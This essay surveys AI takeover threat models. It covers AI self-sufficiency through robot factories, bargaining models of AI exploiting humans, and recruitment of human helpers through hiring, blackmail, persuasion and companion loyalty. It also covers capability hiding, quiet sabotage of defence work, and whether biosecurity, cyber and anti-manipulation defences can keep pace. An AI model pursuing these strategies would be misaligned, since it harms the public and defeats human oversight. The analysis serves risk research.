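AI systems would be self-sufficient if they no longer needed human work to keep going. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a slightly higher standard, requiring a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debates the question with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, believes it might never happen. One of their topics is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but don't write down.

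To become self-sufficient, AI systems would need machines that could do every physical job in their supply chains, from mining copper to replacing a failed pump. They would also need the unwritten knowledge of people like TSMC's engineers. But they wouldn't have to reproduce the whole human economy, because they have no use for farms, clothes or hospitals.

AIs could also run on their existing hardware for a while. If a tenth of their remaining chips failed each year and they took five years to build a chip factory, 59% of the original chips would still work when it opened.

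### How quickly could robots build more robots?

General-purpose robots are still quite limited. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), thinks the main limit is control rather than hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but people had to program every movement in advance.

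Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe how industry might grow once AI can do the thinking. They divide the process into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through cameras and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output would rise about tenfold, as workers became twice as productive, firms ran three times as well, and former office workers doubled the manual workforce.
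- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories.
- **Nanotechnology.** Tiny machines build things much faster than ordinary factories can.

One estimate is that robot factories would take about a year to double their capacity for the first time. US manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines, so if all of that went into new factories, its capacity would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one. A second calculation from the same source starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to make and does $240,000 worth of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories rapidly is expensive, so the estimate is again about a year.

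Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. They think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This is weak evidence about machines that have to make computer chips, and they acknowledge that fruit flies may be too limited a comparison.

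If the world started with 100,000 robots, the first doubling took a year, and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, there would be a billion robots in just under six years. The first three doublings would take about half of that time, so the result depends heavily on the first doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at one point they put that time at "a few years" rather than one. If it were three years, reaching a billion robots would take about 17 years.

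Binder gets a similar growth rate from different data, the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. He estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, because there are few robots today and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double for the first time.

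Both estimates assume AI that can already do the necessary thinking, and Binder says current systems aren't close to that. The estimates also measure growth in production rather than independence from people. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But the people who did that task, perhaps only a few thousand engineers, could still stop the whole system by refusing to do it.

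Davidson and Hadshar expect people to have strong economic and military reasons to build robots, so a patient schemer might become self-sufficient by helping its customers build them, without having to build any in secret.

### Why a stronger AI might leave people something

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how an AI would treat people if it could easily rob them. He assumes that the AI wants more resources and cares nothing for human welfare. In his example, it wants people's zinc to make paperclips.

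He considers four situations. The last column of the table shows whether AI systems would have taken permanent control from people.

| People's position | What restrains the AI | What it does if it is patient enough | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can afford to punish theft | Fines or cuts to its power and computing | Trades, even if it is impatient | No |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI's territory | They would take their future output with them | Takes a modest share | Yes, by AI systems as a group |
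| They can't punish it or leave | They would produce less after losing everything | Taxes them | Yes |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | They produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance for more | Unclear |

Suppose people can't leave. The AI could seize everything and get 100 tonnes of zinc this year, but people would then have little reason to work, so it would get only 10 tonnes in each later year. If it taxed them instead, it would get 40 tonnes every year. An AI that values next year's zinc at 90% of this year's would value taxation at 400 tonnes in total and seizure at 190, so it would choose taxation. It would seize everything only if it valued next year's zinc at less than two-thirds of this year's.

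Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and it cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan.

His argument is a good reply to the claim that a powerful, uncaring AI would immediately destroy everyone. But an AI that taxes a trapped population forever has still taken over, so the model mostly describes how people might live after a takeover, not how likely one is to succeed.

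The result also depends on the AI needing human labour. If the AI could use robots to produce 35 tonnes a year instead of 10 after seizing everything, it would value seizure at 415 tonnes, slightly more than taxation. If the robots could produce 40 tonnes or more, even a very patient AI would do better by seizing everything.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence might still leave zinc production to people to save its computing power for harder problems. He also thinks a self-sufficient AI that didn't want people's resources would have little reason to steal them. If it harmed people as a side effect, such as by polluting, they might pay it to stop. But it is unclear what they could offer if the AI needed nothing they had.

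### How long would people keep their bargaining power?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as an AI needs people less. People and the AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and in the simplest version the AI doesn't care about people. The AI reaches full output only if people get enough resources to keep working. Its independence is the percentage of that full output it could produce without them.

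In Mohseni's main example, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of the total to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that was 50% independent would lose half its output without people, so it would be willing to give up the third they need. One that was 80% independent would give up at most a fifth. Trade can therefore keep people as well off as before only while the AI is less than two-thirds independent.

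Greater capability doesn't change this threshold by itself, because it raises what the AI can produce alone and with people by the same proportion. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent, but doesn't derive this from the model. If AI systems kept needing people for new kinds of work, people could keep their bargaining power.

People could lose out long before an AI is fully independent of them, because an AI that bargains hard would give them only what they need to keep working. In an illustrative scenario where the AI's bargaining power and independence rise together, trade no longer keeps people as well off as before once the AI is about 34% independent.

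The threat of damage also gives people bargaining power. If they could destroy output worth a fifth of the AI's full potential, the 80% independent AI would give up to 40% of the resources to avoid a conflict. But it would then be better off if people didn't exist, which gives it a reason to find a way to remove the threat.

Some people would have more bargaining power than others. If several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, it can play them off against each other until they get almost nothing extra. Individual electricians would probably have little power over it, while the people who controlled TSMC's factories might have a lot. Mohseni warns that such a group might protect itself and leave everyone else worse off.

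People may also not know how much power they have left. Mohseni also finds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that shared their values could have a reason to hide its abilities. A schemer could similarly hide how little it needed human workers, and people might threaten to strike long after the AI had stopped needing them.

### Early and late attempts

In an early attempt, an AI would have to capture the infrastructure it needed without destroying it. Releasing a deadly pathogen would be a poor plan if the AI needed people to run its power stations, even though it might be one of the easier ways to defeat them. The AI would also have to keep control until it became self-sufficient. If people had a 15% chance of regaining control each year, an AI that needed five years would have a 44% chance of keeping control that long, compared with 9% for one that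 needed 15 years. Faster robot production would shorten the time needed, so it would improve the odds of early attempts as well as late ones.

People's dependence on an AI would give it leverage over them. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries relied on it, switching it off in an emergency could hurt people within days, whereas the AI might manage for years without new chips. If it had secured the constant power and cooling it needed, it could outlast a strike by chip workers. An AI might therefore gain the advantage before it was fully self-sufficient.

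If an AI attempts a takeover late, its dependence on human-run infrastructure may offer people no protection. Cotra describes a stage well past AI self-sufficiency, when every country relies completely on an automated military, and thinks it would then be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

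## Would people help an AI take power?

An AI attempting a takeover might find people willing to side with it, as Spain found local allies who did much of the fighting when it conquered Mexico. Human helpers would matter most in an early attempt, before there were many robots. If the AI depended on human-run power stations and chip factories, it would need people who could get into them. Helpers could also move equipment, sign leases, open bank accounts, and let the AI into buildings or computer systems closed to outsiders. They could defend it politically against attempts to shut it down.

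*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists four ways an AI could get people to work for it. It might pay them to break the law, promise them wealth or better health, persuade them with lies or moral arguments, or coerce them with blackmail. Some helpers would not know what they were part of, while others would help knowingly, for money or because they believed in the AI's cause. The most powerful helpers might be politicians or executives who thought they were using the AI for their own ends.

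### Unwitting and hired helpers

The safest helpers for an AI would be people who didn't know what their work was for. It could hide behind a shell company, as Carlsmith suggests, and pay an ordinary firm to install servers. Suppose each person who knows about a takeover plan has a 2% chance of reporting it. Five such people would have a 90% chance of keeping the secret, but 50 would have only a 36% chance. Thousands of unwitting helpers would add little risk, as long as every task looked normal.

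But people who think they are doing a normal job will only do what that job usually involves. A removal firm will move servers into a warehouse, for example, but it won't stop the police from seizing them. Unwitting helpers would therefore be more useful for preparing a takeover than for winning an open conflict, when many of them would realise whom they were working for.

A website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs like these. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). Software posted 99 of them (32.7%) through channels built for programs rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the listings drew 50,953 applications. The site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the listings, including all 99 from software, so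 applicants could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them.

Some of the jobs were plainly shady, such as creating accounts in bulk, impersonating someone or getting around login checks. Seven simple filtering rules picked out 52 suspicious listings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such filter.

This is a long way from recruitment for a takeover. A person may have been behind any of the 99 listings, and Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive signs of AI systems acting on their own, such as an account called "Clawdia" that ordered an urgent delivery. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no record of a hired worker. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other sites and over a longer period before generalizing. It also notes that a good filter would have to spot dangerous combinations of harmless-looking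 tasks. That would be much harder than spotting a request for a fake account, especially if an AI spread the tasks across several sites.

Ten thousand small jobs at $25 each would cost $250,000, which an AI with access to a company's accounts could probably afford. Serious crimes would cost far more and be riskier. Some of the people offering to commit them would be undercover police, and a real criminal might take the money and then sell the information.

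If a plan were discovered, investigators might not realise that an AI was behind it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many customers of AI companies have their records deleted immediately. An AI could act through such a customer's account, and the customer would be blamed. The police might then stop one part of the plan without anyone looking for the rest.

### Threats and promises

Blackmail requires secrets, and people are willing to tell chatbots a lot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked people who talked to an AI for four weeks how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with it. The average answer was 68 out of 100. But blackmail turns the victim against the AI, and the victim can end the scheme by going to the police. It would work better in a late attempt, when the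 AI might control the police, or the victim's income and medical care.

Promises have the opposite problem, because the helper has to trust the AI. Someone who helps it take power in return for a promised fortune can't sue if it doesn't pay, and by then it may no longer need them. Paying in instalments would help, but an early AI, which would generally need human helpers most, might not have much to pay with.

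### Can AI talk people into things?

Karnofsky thinks people overrate the danger of AI persuading strangers to do whatever it wants. In the same interview, in July 2025, he said that a million extra scientists would greatly speed up a scientific field, but a million extra persuasion experts would achieve very little. Political campaigns spend huge sums and barely change how people vote. He suspected that AI did well in experiments largely because researchers asked about subjects that people hadn't thought about and weren't acting on.

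There is now a lot of evidence on how well AI models can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. About two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so someone an AI was trying to recruit might become suspicious if they checked its claims.

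AI can also out-persuade experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues pitted AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models by 4.6 points more. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. An AI talking to a general on the phone might therefore lose much of its advantage.

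Getting people to act is a different problem from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of 14,779 British adults in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Using facts and evidence was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In the research with the debaters, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children.

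These results suggest that Karnofsky was too sceptical about AI's ability to change behaviour. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk of prison, unlike helping an AI take power. The researchers also paid people to have the conversations, whereas a scheming AI would have to bring up the subject itself.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views through hidden persuasion. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, one group's chatbot began to slip in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Everyone else kept a normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of hidden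 persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of that one conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, hidden persuasion shifted views by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered an argument about basic income. The group also rated its chatbot as more biased than other users did, and was less keen to keep using it. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view, and he had named Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the study, as someone whose research might give early warning of dangerous persuasion. But the researchers hadn't trained the chatbot to persuade, and they told it to be subtle and to mention the subject at most once per conversation, so an AI that tried harder to persuade people might do better.

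A scheming AI also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If one in a million of a chatbot's 500 million users would commit a serious crime for it, that would be 500 people. The AI would still have to find them without alarming the people who would refuse, and each failed approach might leave a record. These experiments didn't measure how many people would agree, because none asked anyone to break the law or to help an AI.

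### Companions and a movement for AI rights

Karnofsky worries much more about relationships than about arguments. He thinks people care about their friends more than their beliefs, and will do violent and unethical things when people close to them approve.

In his scenario, AI systems befriend many people and tell them that AI systems are treated unfairly and have no privacy or property. The AI systems might say nothing about this for years and then all speak out at once. He thinks an AI could build a "little political movement" this way. If it got caught doing something harmful, it could say it was protesting its mistreatment. Retraining the AI to stop complaining would make its developer look cruel.

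He asks what would happen if 1% or 10% of the population were totally loyal to an AI companion. In the United States, 1% is about 3.4 million people. They might demand data centres that nobody is allowed to monitor, arguing that AI systems have a right to privacy. If they succeeded, the AI would have a legal version of the secure headquarters Karnofsky thinks it would need.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, expected companies to train their models not to complain about how people treat them. Karnofsky replied that this training might only teach a model to wait for a better moment. Wiblin also thought people would mostly agree to harmless favours, but Karnofsky doubted it.

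A bigger obstacle may be that these millions of people would be loyal to different companions, made by different companies and perhaps with different aims. Many people who wanted AI systems to have rights would also be horrified by the idea of being ruled by them. On the other hand, some of the movement's complaints might be justified, and governments would then find it hard to suppress the movement without also silencing people who were right. Carlsmith expects AI systems will sometimes have a real moral claim to better treatment, and notes that a scheming AI would have reason to appeal to such concerns whether or not they were legitimate.

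Many people already use AI for company. Of the 2,028 British adults in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. In the trial, they had short conversations with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some talked to versions designed to be warmer and more personal, and others to colder ones. On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood. They relied on the AI only about 3 points more, for instance by acting on its advice. At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but after a month the gap was only 4 points.

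Attachment can be stronger among people who choose a companion for themselves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a survey in which users of Replika, a companion app, expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet. Users can also put pressure on a company. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. They were defending a product they loved, though, and there is no good evidence that GPT-4o organised them.

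A few people have acted on a chatbot's behalf or with its encouragement. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. By his account, it asked for a lawyer and he found it one. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after his Replika companion had encouraged him. Chail's case shows that someone attached to a chatbot can be dangerous, but the plan was his own and did nothing for the AI. Lemoine is closer to the kind of helper a scheming AI would want, because he worked inside the company and acted for the chatbot's benefit. But he also told the newspapers, and Google fired him.

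### Leaders who think they are in control

A single head of state could give an AI more help than millions of ordinary followers could, including an army, data centres and official secrecy. Karnofsky describes two ways people might use AI to seize power. A head of state could hand the armed forces to AI faster than more cautious rivals, or someone at an AI company could secretly make a widely used model loyal to them. He guesses that such a human takeover is less likely than one by misaligned AI, but perhaps not by much.

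Anyone who plots to seize power today needs many accomplices, and any of them might expose the plot. As Karnofsky points out, AI could remove that protection by doing the accomplices' work. It would also make the plotter dependent on the AI. Suppose a president uses a scheming AI to spy on opponents, command drones and replace disloyal officers. The AI behaves perfectly until the courts, the press and the generals can no longer stop the president. By then, those institutions can't stop the AI either, and it no longer needs the president.

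Someone who gave a model a secret loyalty would face a similar danger. To keep the secret, they would have to stop the company's safety staff from examining the model closely, but those are the people most likely to notice if it wasn't really loyal to anyone.

Some leaders would take the risk anyway. Carlsmith notes that many people have been willing to risk their lives for power, glory or military victory. Others would overestimate their ability to control the AI. In January 1933, Franz von Papen helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, expecting to control him from inside the government. By the summer of 1934, Hitler was a dictator and his men had murdered two of Papen's close associates.

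But Hitler already led the largest party in parliament, and an early AI would have no such base. Dictators also tend to be suspicious of powerful subordinates. One who distrusted an AI could divide the armed forces among several AI systems, or keep human guards at the data centres with orders to cut the power. An AI that got past these precautions would control only one country and would still have to deal with the others.

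If a dictator conquered the world with an AI's help, it might be hard to tell whether he or the AI had taken over. He would sign every order, whether he had made the decision himself or only approved the AI's suggestion. But if the AI could stop him from changing course or replacing it, the AI would already be in control, even if he never tried to do either.

The AI's reason for helping with the coup determines when its own takeover attempt began. If it helped partly to gain control for AI systems, the coup was part of that attempt. If it was loyal at first and developed other aims later, the attempt began only then, but from a much stronger position.

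Forecasters could count these cases differently. Imagine 20 equally likely futures in which a leader tries to take over the world with an AI's help. The leader and the AI defeat everyone else in eight. The AI is scheming from the start in ten and ends up in control in three of those ten, so its takeover attempts succeed 30% of the time. A forecaster who counted every victory by a leader and an AI as an AI takeover would say 40%. One who considered only AI systems acting without a human partner would miss all three AI takeovers.

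## Can defensive technology keep pace with attack?

An AI with many human helpers might still have to defeat the people who resisted it. Its chances would then depend partly on whether defences against disease, hacking and manipulation improve as fast as the means of attack. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that they could. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's bad ending, people trust AI systems that turn out to be misaligned, and one called Consensus-1 takes control of the world. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

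Buterin expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in this scenario, but he sets that aside. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are today. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029, so he thinks defences should improve dramatically too.

He thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win easily. If such an AI had so much to lose that it would attack only with a chance of success above 80%, defences that cut its chance from 95% to 70% would prevent the attack, even though the AI would probably have won.

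### Disease

Buterin wants to make it harder for any airborne disease to spread. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air in buildings, sensors would let people find out within hours that they were infected, and new treatments would strengthen people's immune systems. He guesses that these measures would cut transmission by factors of about 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18.

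An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A measles case infects about 15 people when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would stop even measles. But the cut is that large only if everyone adopts all three measures. The table shows what happens if each measure reaches only some buildings or people, scattered at random.

| Adoption | Cut in transmission | New infections per case, measles (15 without defences) | New infections per case, early Covid-19 (about 3 without defences) |
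|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 6-fold | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3-fold | 5.2 | 1.0 |

At 75% adoption, the measures would still stop a disease like early Covid-19, but not one like measles.

Buterin also wants sensors that can find viruses nobody has seen before. Ordinary PCR tests can't, because they look for known genetic sequences. If infections doubled every four days, detecting an outbreak at 1,000 cases instead of a million would give people about 40 more days to respond. Health agencies in many countries already look for known viruses in sewage, but finding an unknown one requires reading all the genetic material in a sample, which only smaller programmes had begun to do by the mid-2020s.

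Buterin accepts that people would normally be slow to install defenses such as filters, lamps and sensors. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings by then. That works only if the second-strongest AI is on people's side, though filters and lamps already exist, so people could start installing them without its help.

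His defences wouldn't cover every threat. They wouldn't cover organisms built from mirror-image molecules or mosquito-sized drones, for example, but he doubts that either could give an AI a sudden, clean victory.

The best experimental evidence about attack in this domain is a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real biology laboratory, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This suggests that practical skill was still a barrier, although a trial of this size could miss a modest effect and AI models have since improved. The trial is weaker evidence about a scheming AI, which might hire experts instead.

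An AI might not choose to attack with a bioweapon. Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that this would be "one of the worst strategies" for an AI that wasn't yet vastly superhuman. He argued that it wouldn't put the AI in control of anything, and that it would make people furious and alert to the danger. They might then shut the AI off, or at least trust it with less. Karnofsky makes an exception for a weapon that did far more harm than any known pandemic.

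This seems right for an early attempt, when the AI would also need living people to run its power stations, but it is less reassuring about a late one. Biological weapons could still be a major danger in general. Karnofsky worries about them more than about cyberattacks, because a terrorist may want destruction for its own sake.

### Computer security

Filters and sensors would be little use if an AI could hack into them and switch them off. Buterin therefore says his argument about disease depends on other countries and cities having computer defences that Consensus-1 can't immediately break.

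Buterin expects the "endgame" to favour defenders strongly, though many security experts think attackers will always find a way in. Once good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can use it on their own code before release and prove mathematically that the most important parts work as intended. He expects some flaws to remain in unimportant software, and in programs whose makers misunderstood what people wanted, but not in systems that keep people alive. The dangerous period comes earlier, when an attacker might be the only one with a superhuman bug finder.

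His evidence includes a graph of falling bug rates in top-quality software, but it comes from a survey by an AI research tool, so it shouldn't count for much. His better argument comes from the scenario itself, which imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code, he says, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes.

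Events in 2026 have tested part of his prediction. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and let about 50 partners use it to check important software before attackers had anything similar. Within weeks, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), security was now limited mainly by how quickly people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how quickly they could find them.

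Anthropic publishes a count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, some without outside review, and knew of repairs to 629 of those flaws, about 12%. The true share is probably higher, because some projects make repairs without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

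Companies can repair flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used an Anthropic model to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

Attackers are speeding up as well. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

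Defense can lag behind attack partly because a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, then attacking people who haven't installed the update. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to repair, and users then had to install the repairs. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

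*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of security flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the 2025 figure. The total alone exaggerates the danger, since attackers never use most flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4%. But if the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total does.

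Repairing software in a hurry can cause new problems. Hendrix and Faler describe November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, among others, that rushed repairs may have caused. AI can write repairs too, but *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research in which about half of them failed. Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, shows more hopeful signs. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, thinks the surge of AI-prompted repairs may have peaked. One part of the Linux core recently received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

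So far, this fits both Buterin's prediction of a risky transition and Anthropic's expectation that software will eventually be much safer, but it doesn't yet show that defenders will get there in time. They also have to be very thorough. If a system has 1,000 usable flaws and its owners repair 99% of them, an attacker can still use the remaining ten.

Even successful hacking might not achieve much. Karnofsky pointed out that cyberattacks on infrastructure have done little damage, because people usually restart the equipment by hand within hours. He found even Russia's attacks on Ukraine underwhelming. If attacks got worse, people could disconnect more systems or demand more identity checks, which they avoid now mainly because these measures are a nuisance.

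He was speaking before Mythos Preview, but breaking into a system is still different from causing a catastrophe. An AI that attacked thousands of systems at once might overwhelm the people who restart them, so the historical record is less reassuring about a coordinated takeover attempt than about isolated attacks.

### Persuasion

People also have to want to defend themselves. An AI that controlled what they read and heard might convince them that the danger was imaginary, or that anyone preparing for it was a criminal. Buterin's main defence against this is to give each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them, and warns them about manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin also wants people to get information from many independent sources, so that no single AI can control all the sources.

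He admits that getting everyone to use such tools within the scenario's few years would be very hard. But he thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key company staff had them, and he notes that many already consult several AI models.

The experiments on AI persuasion described earlier tested people who had no AI adviser of their own, so they provide little evidence of how well one would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defenders would build such tools in time. Commenting on Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His warning is fair, because that defence was probably much easier to build than an adviser that could resist a superintelligence, yet nobody had enough reason to build it beforehand.

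Kokotajlo objects that the adviser itself might not be loyal. In his scenario, nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone until it is too late. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story and predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who builds the advisers, because nobody could build them before 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

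### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo accepts that people with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular plan, including a biological attack. But in his picture of the late 2020s, the leading companies have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business. The AI systems curing diseases and designing factories are all misaligned, and they can quietly neglect any defence that would stop them. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski made the same point in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, adding that the AI systems could also produce a poor version of such a defence.

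Tom Davidson thought a company might be able to detect an AI that was withholding its best ideas for defence. The company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo replied that the neglect would look innocent. The AI could run many impressive defence projects while leaving out the ones that mattered, and people would disagree about whether the gaps were suspicious. He compared this to OpenAI, which few people call sinister for failing to pioneer rules that would limit its own power. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the test might work if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed hard. Kokotajlo agreed this would be different, but he expects the company's leaders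 to trust the AI.

Davidson's test would probably catch crude sabotage. It is weakest when the AI understands the subject much better than the experts do, because the experts then don't know which ideas are missing.

The sabotage argument depends on all the leading AI systems being misaligned. If even one near the frontier were trustworthy, people could use it to design defences and check the others' work. Buterin's case is therefore much stronger in a world with several comparable AI systems, at least one of them aligned, than in the world of *AI 2027*.

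Demski's other reply doesn't depend on this. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he expects a superintelligence to find methods that people couldn't list, so arguments that biology, hacking and persuasion might each fail don't show that the AI would fail. An aligned AI could help people prepare for surprises, but if it were less capable than the attacker, it might miss the same method that people missed.

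Some of Buterin's defences would work even against certain threats that nobody foresaw. Clean air slows the spread of a new airborne disease, for example, but it does nothing against a weapon that isn't a disease. Karnofsky gives a reason to take new weapons seriously. He thinks long conflicts depend on starting resources, defending one's own ground, and technology. People would begin with the advantage in the first two, so he expects an AI to need better technology. He mainly fears AI systems that can do research as well as people, in much larger numbers.

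Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead over defenders would be enough for a misaligned AI to win. Davidson replied that large physical projects take years, so six months might not matter much. That seems right for an attack that needs factories and fleets of drones. It is less convincing for hacking, where attackers can already exploit a new flaw within days.

Even successful defences might only prevent a quick defeat. Kokotajlo agreed they could stop Consensus-1 from winning with one sudden strike, and he suspects a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he doubts the defences would win the war. France might protect its power grid from hacking, for example, and still have to fight the robot armies of the United States and China, both run by misaligned AI systems in his scenario. Buterin hopes local authorities will keep control of their own security, but to do that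 France would need a powerful military as well as a secure grid.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about what kind of defence to prefer. Buterin wants to make everyone harder to attack ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over any central system built to do the hunting. Kokotajlo would also prefer this where it is practical, but he points out that society deals with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best protection is to make sure the most powerful AI systems are aligned. He and Buterin agree that defenders would have a better chance if advanced AI came later.

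### Limits that intelligence can't overcome

Some defences might work however clever the attacker was. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's summary of a RAND report, proposes basing safeguards on the limits of computation, information and physics, which would constrain a superintelligence too. They call this a hypothesis and don't claim that any defence would be perfect. The aim is to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

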